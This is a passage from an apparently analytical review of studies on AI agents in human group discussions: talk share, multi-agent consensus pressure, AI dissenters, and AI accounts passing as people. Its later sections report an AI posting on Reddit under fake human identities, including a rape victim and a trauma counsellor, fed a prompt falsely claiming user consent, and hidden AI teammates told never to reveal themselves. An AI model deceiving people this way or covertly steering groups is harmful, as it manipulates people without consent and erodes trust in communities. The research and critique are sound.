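In a team of three, a member who takes half the turns scores 0.50 − 0.33, or 0.17, for participation. To score newness, the program splits each message's vector into a part that lies in directions the conversation has already covered and a part at right angles to them. Suppose a team has only discussed rope, and the next message has a part of length 3 about rope and a part of length 4 about the weather. Its newness is 4 ÷ (3 + 4), or 0.57. A message that only repeats what the team has said about rope scores 0.

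Lamarr scored highest for participation and internal cohesion and lowest for newness and density. High internal cohesion is a bad sign when newness is low, because it means the member is mostly repeating himself.

The scores are only a rough guide, because they compare the content of messages and don't measure whether anyone was persuaded. A student who answers a suggestion about rope with "no, too heavy" has responded directly but may get a low score for responsivity. Long messages also tend to score lower on density. In the original method, a message's vector is essentially the sum of its words' vectors, and the vectors of words with unrelated meanings point in different directions. Four such words, each with a vector of length 1, add up to a vector of length 2, so together they score 0.5 per word, while any one of them alone would score 1. If Lamarr's messages were longer than the students',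 its low density was partly due to their length.

### Turns, words and ideas

Participation share is one member's fraction of everything a group says, and it can differ greatly depending on whether you count turns or words. In *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction*, Choi and Nixon (2026) counted both in 74 teams. Each team worked for 20 minutes on the NASA Moon Survival Task, in which a stranded crew must decide which supplies matter most. Half the teams had three people, and the other half had two people and GPT-4o.

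To measure inequality, Choi and Nixon put the members in order from the least to the most talkative and added up their shares as they went along. They then compared these running totals with the totals for a perfectly equal group of n members:

inequality = (2 ÷ n) × sum of (equal total − actual total) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ n)

The published formula leaves out the 2, but this must be a mistake, because without it no team of three could score above 0.5, and one reported average is 0.64. With the 2 included, a score of 0 means equal shares and 1 means one person did all the talking. For three members, the formula reduces to the largest share minus the smallest.

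| Average inequality | Three people | Two people and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Words | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The teams with an AI took turns at least as evenly as the others, but their word counts were much less even, so counting turns alone would have missed how much GPT-4o dominated. A team would score 0.64 for unevenness in words if, for example, the AI wrote 70% of them and the two people wrote 24% and 6%. Choi and Nixon cite earlier work in which AI teammates wrote nearly four times as many words as people did.

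Choi and Nixon also tried to measure whether the other members took up an idea. Their first method measures how similar a message is to the next four messages from other members, then subtracts its average similarity to random messages from elsewhere in the chat, because everyone is discussing the same supplies. The AI's messages scored 0.05 and people's scored 0.11. The second method searches the next three messages for phrases such as "good idea" and weights them 1, 0.7 or 0.49 depending on how soon they appear. The AI scored 0.25 and people scored 0.84.

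These figures don't show whether people mostly ignored the wordy AI. Choi and Nixon suggest that people may have accepted its ideas without discussing them, which would produce the same low scores. GPT-4o also praised its teammates frequently and they rarely praised it back, so the second method partly measures GPT-4o's politeness.

In an earlier, simpler test, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write conversations in which two speakers ignored a third speaker's ideas, and neither method clearly identified the ignored speaker. Replies such as "Idea A doesn't matter" counted as similar to idea A, and a stray "yeah" counted as approval.

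It's still unclear whether an AI that talks the most is more likely to win the group over to its position. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier single-session experiments in which an AI teammate changed groups' moral decisions. But an AI can do that through what it says as well as how much it says, and none of these studies varied how much the AI said while holding the content fixed.

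There is also some evidence that AI teammates don't make people talk less. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), learners typically sent 10 messages each in groups without an AI, 12 with a supportive AI and 11 with a contrarian one, differences that could have been due to chance. Participation was also about equally balanced in all three conditions. In the charity study, too, the facilitators' words mostly added to what people wrote rather than replacing it. The students who worked with Lamarr could have typed as much as usual and still felt less valued, if much of what they typed went to Lamarr or got no answer from the other student.

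### Where the interface puts the AI

The design of the software also affects how much influence an AI has. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, had 18 pairs of people hold discussions on video calls with a talking AI agent built to join in unprompted and to persuade subtly. Each pair tried three arrangements. In Roundtable mode, the agent sat at a virtual table with the pair and could speak at any time. In Peripheral mode, it stayed away from the table until someone invited it to contribute. In Breakout mode, it was absent from the call, and people had to visit a private room to get its help.

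When the agent was in the shared space, the pairs cooperated more and examined its claims more critically. They also felt social pressure to engage with it, which gave it more opportunities to influence them.

In Breakout mode, each person could decide which of the agent's ideas reached the other. This kept the agent from interrupting, but people became more competitive and used the agent to strengthen the case for what they already wanted. They also didn't notice when the agent tried to persuade them, because it did so by agreeing with them.

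So removing an AI from the group discussion doesn't necessarily reduce its influence on the group. In Breakout mode, the other person hears only a colleague's well-prepared argument and can't tell how much of it came from the AI. A private assistant in a real meeting, such as Microsoft's Copilot, could have the same effect.

Eighteen pairs is a small sample. People also had less control over the agent when it was more prominent, so the experiment can't show whether prominence or control mattered. Testing a prominent agent that speaks only when invited would help separate the two.

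### One, three or five agents

Several agents that agree may provide no more evidence than one. Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and you initially consider yes and no equally likely. If three such advisers answer independently and all say yes, the odds that they are right are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If the three are copies of one model that always give the same answer, the probability is still 70%, because the second and third add no information.

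*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the number of agents sways people when the arguments stay the same. The researchers, at the National University of Singapore, recruited adults online and analysed results from 93 or 94 of them (they give both figures). Participants discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other.

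The researchers wrote the arguments in advance and kept them in the same order. Either a single agent presented all of them, or three or five agents took turns. GPT-4 supplied only brief reactions to what the participant said. Everyone knew the agents were AIs.

The researchers measured opinions on a scale from 1 to 6. When the agents disagreed with participants, those who faced three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view. Those who faced one agent moved an average of 0.16 points away from it, which could easily be chance. The two groups differed by about 0.73 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between people), which is a large effect for a short chat. But when the researchers analysed the topics separately, the number of agents made a difference for video games but not for self-driving cars.

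The researchers checked whether people's opinions became more extreme when the agents agreed with them. They measured how far each person moved away from 3.5, the middle of the scale, so a supporter who went from 5 to 6 moved one point. On average, people moved 0.25 points with one agent, 0.13 with three and 0.58 with five. Only the difference between three and five was statistically significant. Five like-minded agents may well harden an opinion, but the effect didn't grow steadily with each added agent.

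NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups* (2025), the university's own account of the research, reports that five disagreeing agents were less persuasive than three. It attributes this to reactance, the tendency to push back when you feel that someone is trying to limit your freedom to decide. Some participants described feeling "ganged up on".

It is plausible that five agents made many people hold more firmly to their opinions, but the evidence is thin. Song and colleagues report a significant difference between three agents and one, but none between five and three. If five agents had had that effect, people's opinions should have become more extreme, but the groups did not differ significantly on that measure when the agents disagreed.

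The five-agent group was also younger, with an average age of 32, compared with 38 and 39 in the other two groups. Younger participants were generally easier to influence, which should have made five agents look more persuasive, so age can't explain the drop. Younger people were also more likely to report pressure to agree, so age could help explain why more people reported it in the five-agent group. NUS Computing reports that 3% of people felt this pressure with one agent, 12% with three and 20% with five. In groups of about 30, that is one, four and six people.

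The agents took their side because the researchers told them to. The experiment can therefore show how people react when several AIs argue for the same position, but it isn't evidence that AIs would do this without being told to.

### A majority that forms gradually

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, kept the number of agents at three and varied how many opposed the participant. Their 127 participants each considered one question of fact and one of values over four rounds of chat with agents built on GPT-4o. In each round, they reported their opinion on a scale from −50 to 50 and their confidence from 0 to 100.

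In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and the other two supported them. The last, called Diffusion, also began with one opponent and two supporters, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

On questions of fact, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them. The gap with Diffusion was between 0.68 and 1.06 standard deviations, depending on the round. On questions of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent. This makes sense if people treat agreement as evidence, because agreement among three agents might bear on whether a claim is true but needn't change what people value.

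These distances count movement in either direction, though. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, the effect of three opponents just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052). Some people probably moved further from the agents' position. In written comments, people who found the agents repetitive or scripted often suspected coordinated pressure and kept their original view.

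This suggests another explanation for the drop in Singapore. People may resist when they notice that agents are coordinated, which is easier to notice with five agents reading from one script than with three. If so, the drop might disappear with newer models, which can make each agent sound more convincingly distinct than a 2023 script could. This is a guess, since neither team varied how alike the agents sounded.

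Diffusion affected confidence most clearly in the last round, when people who had watched the agents change sides were 0.77 standard deviations more confident than people who still had two supporters. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like growing evidence even if the information hasn't changed, although some participants found the unexplained switches suspicious. Something similar could easily happen in a work chat, where an agent can read another agent's post and adopt its view within seconds. A colleague who opened the channel later would see what looked like one AI persuading another.

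### Would limits on talking help?

A limit on message length doesn't seem to be enough. Lamarr had one, since Nixon's team capped each of its messages at 50 tokens, or roughly 35 to 40 words, and it still talked the most. A limit on turns wouldn't have done much about GPT-4o, which took a fair share of turns and packed far more words into them. It would be better to limit the AI's share of all the words in the conversation. If the AI may have a share s, its allowance is:

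AI's words = people's words × s ÷ (1 − s)

With three people and one AI, an equal share is 25% of the words, so the AI may write up to 100 words for every 300 the people write. The limit should apply only to messages nobody requested, because otherwise a team could use up the AI's allowance by asking for a long document.

In *Out of sync*, Nixon and colleagues put an AI teammate called Alex Ivy, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, into 17 student teams for weekly chats of about ten minutes. The software decided when Alex should speak and held it to roughly 30% of turns, slightly more than an equal share in a typical team of three students and an AI. Alex challenged quick agreement in nine teams, while in the other eight it invited quiet members to speak and drew attention to contributions that others had overlooked.

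Students rated the supportive version of Alex as less helpful in every session. But although its teams at first rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did, they rated it higher by the end. The damage an AI does to a team in its first 18 minutes might therefore fade, and a company that tested an AI teammate for one afternoon wouldn't see that happen.

This doesn't show that the limit worked, because every team had an AI with the limit and there was no team without it for comparison. The researchers also changed both versions after the first session and loosened the restrictions on each role. They argue that this doesn't affect the comparison, because both versions changed at the same time. But the looser restrictions may have helped one role more than the other, and the supportive teams' low starting point comes from the first session, before the change.

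A word limit for AI teammates would probably save people time and make it easier for them to hear each other, but it would do much less to prevent steering. In the charity study, the facilitator that wrote less shifted more money away from Global Fund for Women. An AI limited to one message per meeting could still steer the group by using that message to write the summary.

### Counting sources

When several agents that agree share a source, the most promising remedy is to merge them into one participant. Song and colleagues came close to testing this. When a single agent presented the arguments that three agents had presented elsewhere, people showed no detectable shift towards its view. An operator who runs three copies of a model could do this without losing any of their arguments.

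Agreement between agents is harder to weigh when they come from different companies, as they can in Slack. If two different models agree, that is some evidence that they are right, but weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, because developers train their models on much of the same text and the agents can read each other's posts. A team could keep the agents from seeing each other's answers too early by asking each one privately and revealing the answers together, although nobody in these studies tried it.

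Lee and Lee propose showing people whether agents share tools, memory or sources, preventing an agent from changing its view merely because other agents disagree, and adding a short pause for reflection when opinions converge quickly. These ideas are sensible, but Lee and Lee haven't tested them. Telling people that the agents are AIs is clearly not enough, since participants in Singapore knew that and three agents still influenced them. A label such as "these three agents run on the same model" gives people a better reason to count the agents as one. Researchers could test the label by repeating the three-agent condition with and without it.

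NUS Computing recommends varying the agents' opinions or adding dissenting voices. That might reduce the pressure to agree, but dissent added for balance is as artificial as the consensus. If the evidence favours one side, a group that hears two agents argue for it and one against will think the question is more open than it is.

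## An AI assigned to argue against the majority

An AI's dissent is easier to defend when someone in the group already disagrees but stays quiet. Suppose a junior employee thinks her three managers are about to promote the wrong person. Objecting could cost her a bonus and probably won't change their minds, so she says nothing, and the managers take her silence for agreement. An AI has no bonus to lose, so it could raise the objection at no risk to her.

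Groups have traditionally assigned a person, the devil's advocate, to argue against whatever the group is leaning towards. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews research on why the role is hard to sustain. People often argue weakly for things they don't believe, and a colleague who is always the antagonist struggles to stay on good terms with everyone. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which an LLM devil's advocate improved groups' decisions "under the right conditions" by getting them to look at the information more carefully.

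An AI assigned to argue against the majority can be useful even when it is wrong. A few minutes of questioning could spare the group a bad decision, and a good decision should survive it. A junior employee who disagrees may also find it easier to speak when she isn't the first to object.

### Two ways to disagree

In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) proposed an AI that would take private messages from members who disagreed and present their views to the group as its own. The researchers expected this to protect people who were afraid to speak, but warned that amplifying minority opinions without checking them could introduce new biases.

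The same team (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) then tested the idea in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, comparing it with a simpler design in which the AI wrote all its own counterarguments. Both designs used GPT-4o and posted in a group chat after about every eight messages.

In the simpler design, one part of the system summarised the consensus, which its instructions defined as any position at least two of the four members shared. A second part wrote a reply that first agreed with the group, then gently asked it to reconsider something. A third checked that the AI wasn't repeating itself.

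The relay design added a private channel for the junior member. The system was instructed to paraphrase the junior's messages "as if it were your own opinion", and it posted the rewritten versions under the AI's name. When no private message was waiting, it posted a counterargument of its own. The researchers mixed the two so that nobody could tell which of the AI's messages came from a person. They told only the junior that the channel existed.

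### Three seniors and one junior

The researchers recruited 96 people in South Korea and put them into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" chosen at random. They used three seniors because earlier research had found that pressure to conform grows until about three people oppose you and then levels off.

Each group had 20 minutes to choose which employee to promote to team leader, and another 20 to choose a contractor. Both tasks offered a safe option, a bold one and an unattractive compromise. Seniors had instructions to protect the company's stability, and juniors had instructions to prove themselves with bold decisions. Most people's preferences followed their instructions.

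Juniors also had a reason to keep quiet. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on half of the experiment, explains that seniors expected 20,000 won and juniors 15,000. The seniors would decide afterwards whether the junior deserved the other 5,000. In the end, everyone received 20,000.

Every group did one task without an AI and the other with one of the two designs, so 12 groups tried each design. After each task, participants rated statements from 1 to 7. The researchers measured psychological safety, the feeling that you can speak up without suffering for it, with a single statement, "I feel comfortable expressing my opinions in this group." They measured engagement by counting messages and typed characters.

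### Relaying the junior's views backfired

The 2026 article gives one average without an AI for all 24 juniors. The 2025 report gives a separate average for the 12 in the counterargument groups, which makes it possible to work out the average for the other 12 by subtraction:

| Juniors' average rating | Counterargument groups, no AI | Counterargument groups, with AI | Relay groups, no AI | Relay groups, with AI |
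|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in giving opinions | 3.67 | 4.08 | 4.83 | 3.17 |
| How the group worked (five questions) | 3.92 | 4.68 | 4.28 | 3.45 |
| The final decision (two questions) | 4.08 | 4.96 | 3.79 | 3.38 |

Juniors were more satisfied with the process and the decision when the AI wrote its own counterarguments. Their comfort in giving opinions rose a little, but not significantly. With the relay, their comfort fell by 1.67 points, and they felt more marginalised and less influential.

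Some of the change in comfort could be chance, because the juniors in the relay groups happened to start high and the others low. Extreme averages tend to move back towards the overall average when you measure again. But the relay groups ended more than a point below 4.25, the average for all 24 juniors, so the drop is probably real, although it is based on one question put to 12 people.

Seniors ignored the AI in both designs. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This matters more to a junior when the AI is passing on her opinion than when it is making its own arguments, because she watches the group dismiss her opinion and can't defend it as her own without revealing that she was the source. One junior had expected the AI to win more recognition for their view and felt "a little intimidated" when it didn't.

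There are other possible explanations, since the relay also gave juniors more to do. They had to follow the discussion, decide what to tell the AI and wait for its next turn, by which time the group might have moved on. One complained that the AI had put an idea "too formally". The experiment can't separate the strain of using the relay from the effect of being ignored. Lee and colleagues suggest letting juniors approve the wording and choose when the AI raises their points, which would help separate the two.

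The article also claims, on weak evidence, that the relay increased juniors' participation. Juniors sent about 15 messages each with or without it. They typed an average of 709 characters with the relay and 578 without any AI, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Seniors in the relay groups also typed more, though they had no private channel. The counts probably contain an error as well, because the reported averages are impossible for 12 juniors but fit 13.

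The groups' decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. This figure combines all the conditions, so it can't show whether either AI changed any decisions. The tasks also had no correct answer, so a changed decision wouldn't have shown that the AI helped.

### Facts that only one member has

Juniors may also hold back facts, and a group that lacks them can make a worse decision without anybody disagreeing. Psychologists study this with a "hidden profile" task, in which the best option is clear only when members combine what they know.

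Suppose three people must choose between candidates A and B by counting each one's exceptional qualities. All three know of four for B and one for A. Each person also knows of two more for A that the others don't know about. Each person therefore counts four for B and three for A, but if they shared everything, A would win by seven to four. Groups often miss this because they spend most of their time discussing facts that everyone already knows.

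Hsu (2026), in *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, a master's thesis, put an AI agent into groups of three people doing such a task on LINE, a messaging app. The agent could ask members for information ("inquiry"), combine what they had said ("integration"), do both, or stay out of the discussion:

| Agent's role | Result |
|---|---|
| Inquiry only | Members revealed more unshared facts, but decisions, satisfaction and the sense of autonomy got worse |
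| Integration only | Members found the agent helpful, but did not share enough to decide better |
| Both | Integration offset some of the costs of inquiry |
| No intervention | Highest accuracy and autonomy |

Hsu attributes the inquiry result to members having more facts to think about and no help in putting them together. The thesis also reports a positive interaction between the two functions, meaning that they did better together than their separate effects would predict. This doesn't show that the combined agent helped. To take invented figures, suppose groups were right 60% of the time with no intervention, 40% with inquiry and 50% with integration. Adding the two losses predicts 30% for the combination. A result of 45% would be a positive interaction, but the groups would still have done better without the agent.

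This result conflicts with the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, in which groups with an AI facilitator did much better than groups without one. That facilitator also played devil's advocate when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. After each new message, GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how helpful a summary, a nudge to a quiet member and a devil's-advocate message would each be. The facilitator spoke only if the highest score was above 70. Better timing may partly explain the different results, and Hsu lists the agent's timing among the thesis's limitations.

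It's unclear how much the devil's advocate contributed, because nobody tested it without the summaries and nudges. Groups got credit only for a unanimous correct choice, so greater agreement would have improved their results somewhat even if individual members judged no better. But the facilitator also seems to have helped people share what they knew. When it addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without it.

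### Announced, limited and requested

An AI that deliberately argues against a group is trying to steer it. Its defenders can say this is acceptable because the group knows the AI's role, the role has limits, and someone asked the AI to play it. These conditions distinguish an assigned dissenter from an AI that campaigns for a supplier while everyone assumes it is neutral.

The simpler design largely meets the first two. The AI's messages carried the label "AI Agent", unlike those of contrarian AI teammates that pass as people. It spoke at fixed intervals, mostly asked questions, and had no vote.

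But that limit made it easy to ignore. In the 2025 report by Lee and colleagues, one senior said they found the AI a useful trigger at first but increasingly ignored it as the discussion went on. The team now suggests that groups might have to respond to a counterargument before they vote, for example with a short reply from each member. This would probably make the AI more effective, but it would also let the AI put an item on the agenda that the group couldn't refuse to discuss, which is much more power than asking a question.

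As for the third condition, the researchers, not the groups, requested the dissent. In a company, a manager would probably request it. If she could switch the AI on and off, she could choose to use it only in meetings where she expected to lose. The AI would then argue against her opponents while appearing to oppose everyone equally.

### The author nobody can see

The relay fails the first condition because the AI label misled seniors about whose views they were reading. They knew that an AI had written the posts, but they didn't know that some of its objections came from the person whose bonus they were about to decide.

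This can make one person's view look like two independent views, for example when the junior argues for the bold candidate in the chat and the AI then makes the same case. One senior in a relay group thought juniors would speak more willingly because "at least one person is on the junior's side". The "person" was the AI, which may have been repeating what the junior had told it.

The secrecy has a reasonable defence. Few people object to a suggestion box, which also hides its authors, but everyone who sees a note in one knows that somebody in the group disagrees. With three seniors and one junior, it isn't hard to guess who. The researchers hid the channel to prevent that guess.

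They could have given up some secrecy and still kept part of this protection. Suppose everyone knew that the AI sometimes passed on a member's view but not when. At the rate people typed in the relay groups, the AI would post about eight times per discussion. If two of those posts came from the junior and their content didn't give them away, a senior who attributed any one post to her would have a one-in-four chance of being right. Seniors might also listen more carefully if they knew that some of the objections came from a colleague, since they dismissed the AI largely because it was an AI. Nobody has tested this, and a senior who wanted to punish dissent might act on a one-in-four chance of being right.

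Shen, McMahan and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Say This for Me?*, tested a more open kind of relay with 16 people. Participants sat in the same room wearing headsets that showed a virtual character, Bob, at the table. A member could privately choose a point, and Bob would raise his hand and say it without revealing whose it was. Everyone could use Bob this way, so they could know that he was speaking for someone present. Half the participants said they had used Bob for a point they didn't say aloud, compared with three who had used an anonymous text board that way. The researchers also saw several people take up Bob's points in conversation on three occasions, but never after a post on the board.

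The study is small, and participants still had doubts about timing, ownership and whether Bob would reword their points faithfully. To save members from composing a whole remark, the system drafts three possible points and the member picks one. The member authorises what Bob says, but the AI has already narrowed the choice. A hesitant person who can't find her exact objection on the list might settle for the closest one, and the group would then discuss a concern that nobody quite had.

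Lee and colleagues acknowledge that members of the majority could also use the secret version's anonymity to reinforce their dominance. A senior member with a private channel to the AI could have it raise doubts about a rival's candidate while he stayed quiet and appeared impartial.

### When the majority is right

Even an openly announced dissenter can make a group's decisions worse, because its job is to oppose the majority whether or not the majority is right. With two options, let *p* be the chance that the majority's first choice is correct, and let *f* be the chance that the dissenter changes the group's mind. If it is equally persuasive in both cases, then:

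change in the chance of a correct decision = (1 − p) × f − p × f

If the majority is right 70% of the time and the dissenter changes the majority's mind 10% of the time, the net effect on accuracy is 0.03 − 0.07, a loss of four percentage points. To break even, the dissenter would have to be 2.33 times as likely to change the majority's mind when it is wrong as when it is right. That is possible, since a bad choice has more flaws for a questioner to find, but it isn't guaranteed.

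Hidden-profile tasks are a favourable test for dissent because researchers design them so that members' first impressions mislead them. In Córdova and colleagues' task, each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so at most one of the three could start out with the right answer. An ordinary committee of experienced people may be right far more often, and would then gain less from an AI that disagrees with it.

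The errors may also all lean the same way. In the Korean experiment, the seniors preferred the safe option, so an AI that opposed the consensus was usually arguing against caution. If a company's committees tended to be cautious and it used such an AI in every meeting, it would take more risks without anyone deciding to. The company could check for this by leaving the AI out of randomly selected meetings and comparing the decisions. Selecting those meetings before anyone knew which way the discussions were leaning would also stop a manager from saving the AI for arguments she wanted to win.

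## AI participants that pass as people

Everyone in the Korean hiring experiment knew which messages the AI had posted, even if some of the opinions in them were the junior's. Researchers at the University of Zurich hid the AI's involvement. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used accounts that looked like ordinary people's to post AI-written replies to 1,061 posts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members.

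Members of r/changemyview state an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards its author a "delta". Posters ask for disagreement, so an AI that argued with one wasn't raising an unwanted topic. But the forum's rules ban undisclosed AI content, so members had asked for arguments from people.

### How the accounts worked

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, describes their method. They randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the AI saw only the post. In the personalised treatment, a separate model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which the AI could use in its reply. In the "community-aligned" treatment, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers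 had further trained on comments awarded deltas.

For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher reviewed all the comments to check that none was harmful or unethical.

*META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators' announcement to the forum, lists comments that review let through, in which the AI claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another comment accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths.

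The profiling model's instructions also contained a false story. They said there was no need to worry about ethics or privacy because the users had given informed consent and donated their data, although none of them had agreed to either. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduced the instructions.

### Counting deltas

The researchers measured persuasion by the share of comments that won a delta:

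| Comments | Won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Personalisation made almost no difference. If the treatments were about equal in size, the personalised and generic replies differed by two deltas, which could easily be luck. Training on winning comments seems to have made the replies less persuasive, although they still did better than the average human comment.

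The human baseline is easy to beat because it covers all direct replies to posts, including those that people wrote in a minute, while the AI posted the best of 16 attempts. A comparison with individual users is more informative, and it shows that the AI was roughly as successful as the forum's best debaters. The personalised replies did better than about 99% of people who had commented at least 30 times in the previous year, and about 98% of those who had also won at least 30 deltas before that.

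These figures exclude more than half of the 1,061 posts because the researchers dropped any that someone later deleted. The AI's comments on the remaining 478 earned about 70 deltas. Even if the AI had failed on every deleted post, 70 deltas from 1,061 comments would be 6.6%, more than twice the human baseline. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the accounts' total at 137 deltas, so the AI probably earned some on deleted posts too. The deletions therefore make the size of the result uncertain, but they can't easily explain all of it.

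A delta is also fairly easy to give. A poster may award one because a reply changed their mind, or because they found one point interesting and wanted to be gracious. The researchers didn't check whether anyone still held the new view a week later. They also didn't report separate results for replies with an invented identity, so it's unclear whether the false testimony persuaded anyone.

The draft also claims that users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments. This is only weak evidence that no one suspected it. The moderators had to explain in their announcement that members could discuss the fake accounts there without breaking the forum's Rule 3, which suggests that members hadn't been free to post their suspicions earlier. Reddit had also removed some of the accounts for violating its terms before the moderators knew about the experiment.

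### How it came out

The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, when the researchers disclosed it to them as a step in the study and sent them the draft and a list of accounts. The moderators complained to the university, asking for an apology and for the results to stay unpublished. On 26 April they told the forum's members about the experiment and named 13 accounts that were still active.

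The university's ethics commission first responded by giving the lead researcher a formal warning and promising stricter review. It said that it had no power to stop publication, and it considered suppression disproportionate because the project had produced important insights and the risks were "minimal". The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the commission approved to personalised ones without consulting it again.

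Two days after the announcement, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands. The university then told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish. It said its ethics committee had advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The university said this advice wasn't binding. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers apologised and permanently stopped using the data. That settled the matter for the forum, but the delta figures will probably never be peer reviewed.

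### Was it justified?

The researchers defended the study by arguing that posters on this forum ask for arguments against their own views, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject mattered enough to justify breaking the rules. BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors* reports that they also argued the study was low-risk and could help online communities defend themselves against malicious AI campaigns.

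The researchers had a point about the evidence, because people who are paid to take part in a study know they are being watched and may not care much about the topic. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on anyone. That approach is clearly more ethical, but it can't show whether a particular poster would have changed his mind in a live thread.

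The feasibility argument is much worse. Disclosure would have ruined the study partly because the group would have said no, as its moderators confirmed. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that manipulating people without consent was low-risk. The manual review doesn't help the researchers either, because it means a person could have stopped the false rape testimony and didn't. They could have tested whether AI arguments persuade people without letting the AI claim personal experiences it never had.

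Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried more about the forum itself. She asked whether the community could still serve its purpose if members stopped trusting that they were talking to people. That loss of trust would also hurt honest members, whom others might mistake for bots.

### Kevin, Stuart and Bob

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 905 people could spot an AI passing as a person. The participants had agreed to take part in research, but not to work with hidden AIs, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

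Participants worked in groups of three under the names Kevin, Stuart and Bob. Some groups were all human, and others included one or two AIs. They chatted for ten minutes about one of three tasks: ranking items for survival after a winter crash, deciding whom a self-driving car should protect, or inventing a film plot. Each AI checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of posting each time, or roughly a dozen messages per chat. It wrote casually, made occasional mistakes and was instructed never to reveal that it was an AI. Supportive AIs encouraged people and looked for consensus, while contrarian ones questioned whatever the group was settling on.

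Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether each teammate was a human or an AI:

| | Participants answered "AI" |
|---|---|
| The teammate was an AI | 30.8% |
| The teammate was a human | 27.6% |

Participants identified 30.8% of the AIs and mistook 27.6% of the humans for AIs. Suppose half of a forum's accounts are AIs and its members judge them as these participants did. When a member calls an account an AI, the chance of being right is 0.308 ÷ (0.308 + 0.276), or 53%, which is only slightly better than guessing at random. Suspicion would therefore be a poor way for a group to police itself, which supports Gilbert's worry about honest members.

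The AIs' manner still affected the groups. The coefficients below are in standard deviations and compare each kind of group with all-human groups. Participants rated their own psychological safety, and independent raters who didn't know which groups had an AI scored the discussions.

| Group | Psychological safety | Discussion quality |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, one supportive AI | +0.15 (not significant) | +0.59 |
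| Two people, one contrarian AI | −0.67 | −0.86 |
| One person, two contrarian AIs | −0.88 | Not significant |

These effects are large, but they may not apply to all three tasks. The statistical model allowed the effects to differ by task, and in such models the main coefficient often describes a single reference task. These estimates have between 51 and 67 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent groups that inform them), which seems more consistent with data from one task than from all 572 groups in the study.

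Contrarian AIs also did some good. In the survival task, people who had worked with another human and a contrarian AI improved their own rankings by 0.88 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*, a smaller analysis by some of the same researchers, covered 212 people and 64 AIs in 92 groups. Supportive AIs led groups to combine ideas and seek consensus, while contrarian ones prompted more critical reasoning and more open conflict. How much people learned depended on the quality of their reasoning, not on how much they talked.

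Yan and colleagues call their result a "social blindspot" because the AIs influenced people who hadn't recognised them. The effects remained after the researchers controlled for each participant's ability to tell AIs from humans. But every AI was hidden, so the experiment can't show whether hiding them made a difference. It also included no human contrarians, and ten minutes with one might have lowered psychological safety just as much.

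### What a label changes

The obvious remedy is to label the AI. In the experiments so far, labels have done very little to make it less persuasive.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some people were told that an expert AI wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. On average, the message raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and by −1.04 points compared with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80), and neither difference was significant. Among older people, however, the message raised support by about three points less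 with the AI label than with the human one.

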